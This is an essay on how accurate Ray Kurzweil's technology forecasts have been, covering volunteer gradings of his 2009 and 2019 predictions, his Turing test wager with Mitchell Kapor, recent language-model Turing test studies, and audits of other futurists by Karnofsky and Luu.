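Rennie's main example of a loophole comes from a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, the prediction was false. If he meant that smaller devices would take over much of what computers did, that had arguably happened already, since smartphones and pocket computers were on sale in 2005. Rennie also considers how original Kurzweil was in predicting, in 1990, that people would use portable computers to reach worldwide information services. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone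 numbers and chat with strangers.

Rennie also describes a passage in the 1999 book that makes it hard to know which statements to grade. In the main text, Kurzweil predicts only that a new class of drugs will help to reduce cancer. In an invented conversation, a woman from the future tells him that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he answers that this wasn't a prediction he was willing to make. The modest claim in the main text is much easier to defend than the bolder one in the conversation, which failed.

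The complaint about originality affects how much credit Kurzweil deserves but not his hit rate, because a prediction can be true even if everyone else made it too. The complaint about loopholes is more serious for a grader, because it concerns whether the predictions can be scored at all.

Kurzweil mainly replies that his critics pick out his failures. He says one critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored almost all the rest. He is right that a handpicked list can't give a hit rate, whoever picks it. He also objected to the word "foolproof" in Rennie's article, and the magazine admitted that an editor had inserted it after Rennie checked the text.

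The argument started again in March 2012, when Alex Knapp criticised the 2009 predictions in *Forbes*. Kurzweil responded with his own analysis, and *Ray Kurzweil claims 2009 predictions mostly inarguably accurate* quotes part of his defence. He said that even technologies that were still far from widespread, such as self-driving cars, "were considered crazy and centuries away" when he made the predictions. He added that people forget how different the late 1990s were, with no Wikipedia, no social networks and very primitive mobile phones. He was arguing that the predictions were difficult, which could earn him credit for seeing the direction of change, but doesn't make a prediction about 2009 true if the technology wasn't in use by then.

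### Armstrong's sample and the volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the 2012 database, counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter. To avoid handpicking, he drew ten at random and graded them himself. *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that five were true to some extent, four false to some extent, and one impossible to classify. If 86% of the paragraphs had been right, a random ten would contain five or fewer right ones less than 1% of the time.

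Armstrong graded at least one prediction more generously than Kurzweil did. Kurzweil had predicted that people would routinely talk to computers to get information or do simple business, often with an animated character on the screen. In 2010 he marked this only partially correct. Armstrong, who allowed two extra years for every prediction, marked it weakly true because Apple's voice assistant Siri had since become popular. But a reader who graded the same ten paragraphs and required every part of each to be right gave Kurzweil only 10 to 20%.

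To reduce the influence of any one person's judgement, Armstrong divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers to grade them on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and marked as many as they wanted, on a scale of true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false (*Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, Armstrong, 2013).

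The volunteers were to judge the predictions against conditions in the United States up to 2011. They had to decide what words such as "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and whether that reader could have profited from believing a prediction. They were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt or penalise trivial ones, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true.

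The volunteers made 531 assessments: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 58 undecided, 73 weakly false and 172 false. Armstrong puts the hit rate at 42%, including "weakly true", although the counts come to almost 43%. Another 46% of the assessments were false or weakly false. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, assessed all 172 statements and so supplied almost a third of the assessments, but weighting the volunteers equally changes the results by only about one percentage point.

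A second group graded the predictions on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for helping. These volunteers chose which statements to assess, and they could see earlier answers and add second opinions, so their grading is less reliable than the first group's. Their 204 assessments were harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

| Grader | Predictions graded | Right, including "essentially correct" or "weakly true" | Plainly wrong |
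|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 32% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 41% |

The first row counts the two predictions that Kurzweil thought were ten years off as wrong. Leaving out undecided marks, a category Kurzweil didn't use, would raise the nine volunteers' figure to 48%. Other graders have given much lower figures. Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* gives Kurzweil an accuracy of 7%.

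Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. A forecaster who counts most of his misses as successes has little reason to change his methods, so Kurzweil's confidence in his later predictions, including his date for human-level AI, is weak evidence that they are right.

### Where one prediction ends and the next begins

The counts of 108, 147 and 172 appear to come from dividing the same text in different ways. Kurzweil gave the first two for the 2009 predictions in his 1999 book, and Armstrong took his 172 statements from the same book. But in his January reply Kurzweil gave only totals for the 108, so nobody can match them one by one with the later list.

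The longer lists sometimes divide the same text differently. Kurzweil counts the five-sentence passage about talking to computers as one prediction, while Armstrong's list has a separate entry for the sentence about animated personalities. Elsewhere Kurzweil divides the text more finely. He splits one sentence about computer games into the claim that they surround players with sights and sounds and the claim that satisfactory all-round touch isn't yet available. He marks both correct, so he gets credit for predicting that a technology that didn't exist in 1999 still wouldn't exist in 2009.

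Splitting a passage into separate predictions can change its score. Kurzweil wrote, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and then, "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional". Armstrong graded the passage as a whole in his sample of ten and marked it false, reasoning that the contrast with local roads implied that intelligent highways would be common, and they weren't. In the list of 172, the two sentences are separate statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives the passage a score of 50% instead of 0%.

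Readers of Armstrong's results disagreed about whether to grade Kurzweil's prediction about roads as one claim or two. One argued that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so a grader should count both. Another replied that the sentence about local roads only clarifies the one before it, because saying that intelligent roads are mainly for long journeys already implies that local roads are ordinary. The second reader has the better case. Local roads were conventional in 1999, and saying they would stay that way is informative only if other roads have changed.

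The nine volunteers were told to judge each statement separately from those around it, so Kurzweil got credit for the one about local roads. The Youtopia volunteers were not given this rule, so they were freer to treat such a statement as part of a failed prediction. This may explain some of the difference between the two groups' grades.

Splitting a passage into separate predictions can raise or lower the hit rate. Suppose ten passages each contain a bold claim and a cautious qualification, and half of the bold claims and all of the qualifications come true. A grader who requires the whole passage to be right gives 5 out of 10, or 50%, while one who grades each part separately gives 15 out of 20, or 75%. Now suppose one passage contains four statements, and the first fails along with the other three, which depend on it. Six unrelated statements come true. Counting the passage once gives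 6 out of 7, or 86%, while splitting it gives 6 out of 10, or 60%.

Splitting can't explain most of the disagreement between Kurzweil and the volunteers, though. Even if Armstrong's list were Kurzweil's 147 predictions plus 25 failures, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74% of it. The two sides must have graded many of the same claims differently.

### Whether the volunteers were fair

One possible reason is that the volunteers didn't know enough about technology. Someone who has never heard of a product may mark a prediction false even though the product exists. The reader who regraded Armstrong's ten paragraphs would have made this mistake on one of them if Armstrong hadn't linked to a news report about the device.

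This objection works for predictions that something will exist, but it's much weaker for predictions that most people will use it. A technology that is new to several people who follow the subject probably isn't common. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and seeing how many marks they changed. That would have measured the effect of ignorance, but nobody seems to have tried it.

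The volunteers may also have been less charitable than Kurzweil, who tends to resolve ambiguities in his own favour, which the volunteers were told not to do. Counting every undecided and weakly false mark as a success would raise the nine volunteers' hit rate from 43% to 68%, still well below 86%. To close the gap, many of the plain "false" marks would have to be mistakes too. Some may be, since a volunteer who took "computer" to mean a laptop would firmly reject a prediction that Kurzweil thinks phones fulfilled.

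A commenter on Armstrong's sample of ten suggested a way to test whether assessors are too willing to accept whatever they read. Some assessors would see a prediction as Kurzweil wrote it, such as that a technology would be ubiquitous, and others would see the reverse, that it wouldn't. If the shares agreeing with the two versions added up to more than 100%, they would show this bias. The commenter expected this result, which would mean that ordinary grading overstates Kurzweil's accuracy.

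Trivial predictions also raise Kurzweil's hit rate. Armstrong told the volunteers to ignore triviality because many things seem obvious only in hindsight. That rule is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it lets forecasters raise their hit rates by adding safe statements. If any well-informed person in 1999 would have expected 30% of the 172 statements, and all of those came true, an overall hit rate of 42% would leave only 17% for the rest. If just 10% were that safe, the hit rate for the rest would be 36%.

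Many of the statements also depend on the same developments. Continued growth in computing power, for instance, affects predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software. The first four of the ten parts of Kurzweil's self-assessment contain 77 predictions, eight of which depend on computers understanding speech. He marks three of those eight correct or essentially correct, compared with 64 of the other 69. Speech recognition spread more slowly than he expected, and this one error produced five of his ten misses in those parts. The 172 statements therefore amount to far fewer than 172 independent tests, and his hit rate could have been quite different if one or two technologies had developed faster or slower.

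The hardest problem in judging Kurzweil's hit rate is that nobody knows what rate someone else would have achieved. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, because a detailed prediction can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. But when readers asked what rate chance would produce, nobody could give one. Randomly generated statements would be a poor comparison anyway, since anyone with ordinary knowledge of the world could do better.

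Readers suggested several ways to compare Kurzweil's predictions with other people's judgments. One remembered reading the book in high school when it came out and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. That copy, if found, would show what one interested teenager considered plausible at the time, though agreeing with a prediction is easier than thinking of it. Another reader suggested grading a 1998 book by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to foresee the future psychically. He predicted that there would be an AIDS vaccine by 2008 and that the average computer that year would have 128 megabytes of memory. His book would set a low standard, but it has the advantage of having been written before Kurzweil's came out.

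A better comparison would be with engineers or technology journalists who answered the same questions in 1999, but no such answers seem to exist. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, which asked volunteers to mark 105 of those predictions on the same five-point scale, also lacks this comparison. Anyone who wants a baseline for predictions made today would have to ask other people the same questions before the answers are known.

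## Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 and 2029

In 2020 Armstrong organised a second grading, of the predictions for 2019 in the same 1999 book. He divided them into 105 statements and again asked for volunteers. Forty-six signed up and 34 returned their marks, making 3,078 assessments. Each statement received about 29, compared with about three when nine volunteers graded the 2009 chapter, so any one person's opinion matters much less.

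### The marks for 2019

Armstrong kept the five-point scale, the random order and the instruction to ignore how trivial a statement was. He asked the assessors to work down the list from the top and to use their own interpretation where the wording was unclear. Because ten of them didn't mark every statement, listing the statements in the order of the chapter would have given its opening topics more weight.

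They also had to judge the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the pandemic. This mattered for Kurzweil's predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, which were false in 2019 but looked true a few months later. Kurzweil had been describing normal life, so the emergency of 2020 would have been a poor reason to give him credit.

About 12% of the marks were true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and just over half false. About 24% were therefore true or weakly true, down from 43% for the 2009 predictions. Before looking at the results, one reader wrote down a guess that Kurzweil would do worse than before, with 35–45% of the marks false, but the actual share was higher.

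The two hit rates aren't strictly comparable, because Kurzweil's predictions had two extra years to come true in the earlier grading but not in this one. Still, two more years would close the gap only if they changed about a fifth of the 2019 marks from wrong to right, which seems unlikely.

### Where the assessors agreed

To measure agreement, Armstrong turned the marks into numbers, from 1 for true to 5 for false, and calculated their standard deviation for each statement. The standard deviation is 0 if everyone gives the same mark, about 1.4 if the marks are spread evenly over the five options, and 2 if half the assessors say "true" and half say "false". The average for the 105 statements was 0.97, roughly the result if half the assessors marked a statement "false" and the other half "cannot decide". Armstrong called this a medium tendency to agree.

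Because "false" was by far the most common mark, assessors would have agreed some of the time by chance. If they had handed out marks at random in the overall proportions, the standard deviation would have been about 1.46, compared with the actual 0.97. The corresponding variances are about 2.1 and 0.9, so roughly half of the variation in the marks came from assessors disagreeing about the same statement, and the rest came from differences between the statements.

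A typical statement received 29 marks, so its average is accurate to within about a third of a point. A reader worried that somebody would take 5 to mean "true", but one assessor making that mistake would have raised the hit rate by only about one percentage point. However, averaging can't remove any bias the assessors shared, and they had all answered a call on the same forum.

The assessors agreed perfectly on five statements, and marked all five false. Kurzweil had predicted that phone calls would routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images, and that people could mistake a projected person for one who was physically there. He had also predicted that a fully convincing environment for the sense of touch would be widely available, that such technologies would be popular for medical examinations and sex, and that people would often prefer them even when their partner was nearby.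 All five concern virtual reality, and the last three depend on simulating touch all around the body. Kurzweil correctly predicted that this technology wouldn't exist in 2009, but wrongly expected it by 2019.

The two statements with the best marks are about society. The most accurate, with an average mark of 1.3, was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defends this as a real prediction because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. That's fair, but anyone who assumed that social problems last would also have got it right. The second, at 1.4, was that people would try to protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would still be a major issue because databases would record almost everything they did. This prediction deserves more credit because the detail about databases was specific and far from obvious in 1999.

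The most divisive statement was that computation would be everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7, close to the maximum, so many assessors must have chosen opposite ends of the scale. They may have differed over how strictly to read "everywhere" and "rarely". The next most divisive, at 1.6, was that electronic devices had "fully replaced" spinning disks and other electromechanical parts. Armstrong considered this simply false, but some assessors evidently read "fully" more loosely.

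Kurzweil predicted that people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own pattern of connections. Assessors most often marked this "cannot decide". One reader objected that anatomists had known it for a century or more, and suspected that Kurzweil had included it only to introduce his next sentences, about building machines that use the brain's methods. Armstrong replied that he had extracted everything phrased as a prediction, without judging whether it was trivial. This kept his own opinions out of the list, but it meant assessors had to grade a statement that hardly predicted anything.

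### Whether Kurzweil was right but early

Kurzweil's defenders sometimes argue that only his dates are wrong, and that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. In one version of this defence, everything arrives ten years late. In the other, everything happens half as fast as he expected, so a change he placed twenty years after 1999 takes forty.

| Kurzweil's date | If he is ten years early | If progress is half as fast |
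|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

Both versions move the 2009 predictions to 2019, but they move the 2019 predictions to different dates, which makes it possible to test one version against the other. If Kurzweil is ten years early, most of the 2019 predictions should be true in 2029. If progress is half as fast as he expected, the world of 2029 should look like the one he predicted for 2014, and most of the 2019 predictions won't come true until 2039. One reader of Armstrong's results gave the ten-year version about a 15% chance of being right and the half-speed version 25%. Armstrong himself didn't expect such a regular pattern, only that some predictions would prove right, some premature and some wrong.

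A better score in 2029 wouldn't by itself confirm either version. As Armstrong notes, most of the predictions will stay true once they become true, so their score should rise whatever kind of mistake Kurzweil made. A grader would also have to check whether the predictions were all late by a similar amount.

Remote meetings are an exception to the pattern. A reader pointed out that for about ten years before the pandemic, people could have held most of their meetings and classes online but didn't want to. The technology arrived in time, but Kurzweil misjudged how people would choose to use it, an error that more time won't necessarily correct.

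Conversational AI has made some of the other predictions look better. Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to routinely get information by talking to computers, which is much easier to accept now that chatbots can hold a spoken conversation. In July 2024 a reader commenting on Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI* judged that most of a list of 11 predictions hadn't happened by 2009 but certainly had by 2024. One person marked a short list that may not have been typical, so the comment illustrates the defence without testing it. Better chatbots also don't make the predictions about touch and projected images look any better. If speech arrives and convincing virtual touch doesn't, a single delay can't explain all of Kurzweil's errors.

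Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029, but anyone who excuses his earlier misses by adding ten years should presumably add ten years to this date too. The half-speed version of the defence would move it to 2059. A defender could reply that AI is running ahead of the other technologies he predicted, but would then need a separate delay for each technology, and could excuse almost any prediction that way.

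Kurzweil doesn't use this defence himself. In a 2025 interview (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*), he said that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were correct "within one year". Asked whether he wanted to change his 2029 date, he said he saw no reason to.

### The prediction for 2029

Kurzweil treats human-level AI and a passed Turing test as one prediction. In his 2005 book, he expected computers to pass the test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*). He kept 2029 as the date for human-level AI in his 2024 book, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian press report.

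In the 2025 interview, Kurzweil described AGI as the ability to do what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time. No human can do that, so a machine could pass for a person in conversation and still fall far short of AGI by his definition. A machine that met the definition could also fail to pass for a person. He agreed that it would have to "dumb itself down" to pass, because solving a four-day problem in 40 seconds would reveal that it was a machine.

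Kurzweil combines passing the Turing test and reaching AGI because he believes no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence. If he is wrong, a grader will need separate verdicts on the two for 2029. The test will be easier to grade than AGI because Kurzweil has bet on it under written rules.

### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

The other party to the bet is the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who predicts in *Bet 1* (Kapor, 2002) that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the full rules, which Kurzweil prepared in consultation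 with Kapor.

Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, sit on a committee of three and together choose the third member. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses. The committee appoints three judges and three "human foils", people whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text message for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The computer and the foils may invent life stories. The rules exclude people whose intelligence has been enhanced by machines, so a foil couldn't consult a chatbot.

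At least two of the three judges must decide that the computer is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils. For example, if the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 4, its median is 3, so at least two foils must have medians of 3 or lower.

The second condition is hard even for a person to meet. A fourth human in the computer's place would finish in the top half about as often as anyone else, so they would pass somewhat more than half of the time, because ties count in their favour.

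Each session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. Suppose a machine is indistinguishable from a person and passes each trial half the time. It would pass at least one trial in three about 88% of the time, at least two 50% of the time, and all three about 13% of the time. The committee will presumably have to settle the number when it writes the detailed procedure. The bettors can also agree to change the general rules if these prove inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. If either bettor is unavailable, the committee can make such changes.

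### Tests with language models

In 2014, long before the current language models, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Knibbs, in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*, describes the standard as fooling judges more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. But *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figures of five minutes and 70% correct identifications come from his prediction for about 2000. His criterion was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine as when trying to tell a man from a woman.

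Kurzweil stood to gain if people accepted Goostman's success, but he rejected it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript in which he found the program lacking and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

Language models have since done much better. In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each participant talked for five minutes with either a person or a machine. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They judged real people to be human 67% of the time, so they could still partly tell GPT-4 from a human.

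A direct comparison should be harder for a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then chose which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid workers recruited online. Each played eight games, some as the interrogator and others as the human witness. The 1,023 games that counted had a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

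Two of the models also played with a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human. A machine that interrogators couldn't tell from a person would score about 50%.

| Machine | Students | Online workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
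| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human almost three times out of four. ELIZA's low score rules out simple guessing by the interrogators. GPT-4.5's result held in both groups, but LLaMA did significantly better than chance only among the online workers.

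Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, argues in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that the result depends on tricks. He objects that the models had to be coached into a persona, and that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona. The second objection is weak because ELIZA led GPT-4o by two percentage points in about 130 games each, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and both GPT-4.5 and LLaMA scored higher than ELIZA overall even without a persona.

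The coaching is a better objection to treating the result as proof of intelligence, but it wouldn't matter for the wager, because the wager's rules allow invented histories and don't limit how anyone prepares the software.

### Why the experiments don't settle the wager

Neither experiment meets the terms of the wager, although a machine could reach the wager's pass mark. If each of three judges independently had a 73% chance of taking the machine for a human, at least two would do so 82% of the time. This comparison is rough, because interrogators in the experiment had to choose between two witnesses, while the wager's judges give a separate verdict on each of four witnesses. The more important differences are the length of the interviews and the choice of judges.

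| | 2025 experiment | Kapor wager |
|---|---|---|
| Length | five minutes for both witnesses together | two hours for each candidate |
| Judges | students and paid online workers | three people chosen by the committee |
| Candidates | one machine and one person | one machine and three people |
| Verdict | which of the two is human | human or machine for each, and a ranking |

At the experiment's pace, a two-hour interview would run to about 230 messages instead of eight. The model's persona prompt included instructions to keep most replies under five words and show little knowledge of the world. That is easy to keep up for five minutes, but over two hours a judge could ask for longer answers and check whether they were consistent. Kurzweil himself said that machines hadn't quite mastered a consistent personality in 2025.

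There is little evidence about how much the extra time would help. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) had people read group discussions and pick out the human participants. They were right 61% of the time, and the length of a discussion made no significant difference. But readers can't question a finished discussion, so this result is weak evidence of what a determined interviewer could learn in two hours. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer tests might be harder.

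The judges could matter just as much. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that there is no single Turing test, and contrasts tests where ordinary people have a friendly chat with tests where AI experts probe for weaknesses. The 2025 games were mostly friendly chats. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of them and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a model drop its instructions, but few did.

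It isn't clear that expertise would help judges. In 2025, people who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, weren't consistently better at spotting the machine. But *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a leading model passed a Turing test in Finnish, partly because it could reproduce things the judges didn't believe a machine could. Judges with a better idea of what current models can do might have avoided that mistake. The two findings are compatible, since using a chatbot every day isn't the same as knowing how to expose one. The wager's rules don't require expert judges, but when arguing their cases, Kurzweil wrote of a competent judge and Kapor of a smart judge "bent on exposing" the machine.

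### The bettors' arguments since 2002

Kapor set out his case when he made the bet, and it also appeared as *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). He argued that a computer has no body, senses or feelings and so can't have human experiences. He also argued that most of what people know about physical and emotional life is tacit and unwritten, so a machine couldn't learn it from books, and a good judge would expose the machine by asking about it.

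The 2025 experiment is evidence against this, at least for short conversations. The models had learned largely from text, yet questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify them. Apparently people have written enough about their lives for a machine to discuss human experiences plausibly for five minutes. Kapor's argument could still hold for two hours of careful questioning.

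Even if Kurzweil wins his bet on the date, he was only partly right about how engineers would reach human-level software. In 2002 he expected them to do it mainly by working out how the brain functions, perhaps with the help of scanners the size of blood cells. The language models that now do well in Turing tests didn't come from a detailed copy of the brain. He was closer when he predicted that a machine would read the world's literature and millions of websites, and he was right that computing power would keep growing quickly.

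In the 2025 interview, Kurzweil said he had always expected a period of about five years in which some people would claim that machines were passing the test and others wouldn't believe it. He thought this period had begun and that everyone would agree by 2029. This fits what he said in 2014 about dubious claims. Universal agreement is a different standard from the wager's, and a vaguer one. The committee could rule for Kurzweil while many people remained unconvinced, or for Kapor while most people thought the test had been passed years earlier.

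Kurzweil also recalled a Stanford conference of several hundred AI experts in about 2000, where the consensus was that a machine would take a hundred years to pass the Turing test and he alone said thirty. If a machine passes by 2029, or even a few years later, he will have been much closer than they were. But we have only his recollection of this, and his date was less unusual than his account makes it seem, because most surveys of human-level AI have given medians of 30 to 40 years.

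Forecasters now favour Kurzweil to win the wager. By September 2025, 524 people had answered the Metaculus question about it, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and their combined forecast gave him an 85% chance. On a separate Metaculus question, about when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, 174 forecasters gave a median date of April 2029, which implies only a little over an even chance by the end of that year. The forecasts may differ because different people answered each question, or because forecasters expect the wager's committee to set an easier test.

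## Two audits of other futurists, and why graders disagree

Kurzweil's hit rates have no baseline, but two audits from 2022 offered a rough substitute by grading other futurists. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, concluded that the futurists he graded had done fine, while the blogger Dan Luu concluded that those he graded had done very badly. The two men graded different people, but they also disagreed about what makes a prediction right.

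### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky thinks advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. People often reply that nobody can foresee events so far ahead, and the economist Tyler Cowen has asked how well past thinkers did if we exclude those who are famous for having been right. Karnofsky responds in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* by examining the records of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because he vaguely remembered that people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. Because they were famous for their stories, the audit graded only their nonfiction books, essays and interviews.

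Choosing the Big Three may not have removed selection bias entirely. One reader of Karnofsky's post suggested that a writer whose imagined future soon looks ridiculous is unlikely to become a classic, so the three may owe part of their standing to foresight. Another pointed out that Asimov wrote a lot of popular science and was a well-known futurologist.

Karnofsky commissioned the work from Arb Research, which did it in about eight weeks. Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and found the predictions by searching for text patterns and by reading. Arb and its contractors marked each one as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Arb dropped predictions unrelated to technology. Most of the rest had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average lead time of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky then left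 out the few with lead times under 30 years.

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the prediction was already common knowledge, a 2 that experts agreed on it, and a 3 that it was speculative but followed a trend. A 4 meant it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and a 5 that it was "prescient", with no trend to go on.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, leaving out the ambiguous group | Hit rate, counting that group as wrong | Difficult predictions (4 or 5) right |
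|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky found Asimov's record quite impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also predicted vehicles travelling a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thought Clarke's record was solid but less impressive, because many of Clarke's correct predictions were only that progress would be unexciting. Karnofsky called Heinlein's record really bad, since several of the correct predictions in it were obvious, such as that nobody would travel through time.

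Surprisingly, Asimov and Clarke were right slightly more often on predictions rated difficult than on the others, where their hit rates were 42% and 45%. Chance could explain this, but so could hindsight, because Arb's raters knew how things had turned out. A word like "prescient" can lead raters to save the top rating for predictions that came true, although hindsight would also lower the rating of a correct prediction by making it look obvious.

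Readers also found individual grades that were debatable. Heinlein wrote in 1949, eight years before the first satellite, that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because the surrounding passage is about old people retiring to the Moon, so it seems to mean travel for ordinary people. Arb had marked Heinlein right for predicting that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continental radar net. A reader objected that this was a plain miss, and Arb's data collector moved the prediction to the ambiguous group. Another reader questioned a prediction of permanent space cities within ten years, attributed to a 1990 book by Asimov. Most of the book's predictions were for 2000, but this passage gave no date more precise than "by the year 3000", so the data collector stopped counting it as resolved.

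Karnofsky admits that no benchmark separates "fine" from "bad", and he invites readers to judge the predictions themselves. He argues that the three men put almost no effort into their guesses, while today's AI forecasts draw on surveys, long reports and explicit probabilities. Even if today's forecasts are only as good as Asimov's hard predictions, or as bad as Heinlein's, he thinks they are good enough for people to take the possibility seriously.

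The predictions most like a forecast of AI's arrival were difficult, purely about technology and definitely dated. Arb graded 11 of these right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous. With only 18 clear results, the underlying hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. That rate is also weak evidence about any one claim. A reader objected that Karnofsky's own predictions, of AI that does science far better than people and of minds running on computers, are much more dramatic than anything in the sample.

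### Luu's grades for professional futurists

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people whose records he already knew. He left out six of them for reasons such as having made no predictions that had come due. Stephen Hawking's, for example, were mostly too far in the future to grade. He graded the other eight on their predictions as written. If a prediction joined several claims with "and", he counted it as correct only if all of them were true, and he counted near misses as wrong. He didn't grade statements that something "may" happen, because nothing could prove them wrong.

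| Futurist | What Luu graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dixon | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | a Wikipedia list of his predictions | 7% (4 of 59) |
| Michio Kaku | the opening part of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Gerard O'Neill | two books from the early 1980s | about 0%, but few had come due |
| Jacque Fresco | *Looking Forward* (1969) | none right, but few had come due |
| Buckminster Fuller | one interview | 0%, but very few predictions |
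| John Naisbitt | *Megatrends* | too vague to score |
| Alvin Toffler | *Future Shock* (1970) | mostly too vague to score |

Luu blames these results on a few habits. Most of the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew little about the subjects, and didn't study their own failures. They also assumed that exponential trends would continue. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would grow by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual growth at 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

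Futurists made such errors even when they had talked to experts or got a trend right. Kaku, a physicist who called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous", interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book but still expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020. Dixon correctly foresaw that phone lines would become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005.

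For contrast, Luu looked at people he remembered as having been right. Steve Yegge, a programmer, made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years, and Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9. Luu also admires memos from the 1990s in which Microsoft's leaders foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. The memos gave no dates, so he couldn't score them. He thinks these people did well because they knew their subjects in depth and, unlike most futurists, criticised their own mistakes.

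The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets. He mostly bets against people who have made unlikely claims, so his perfect record shows good judgement about which bets to take. Luu points out that someone using this method can't predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan bet, for example, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month.

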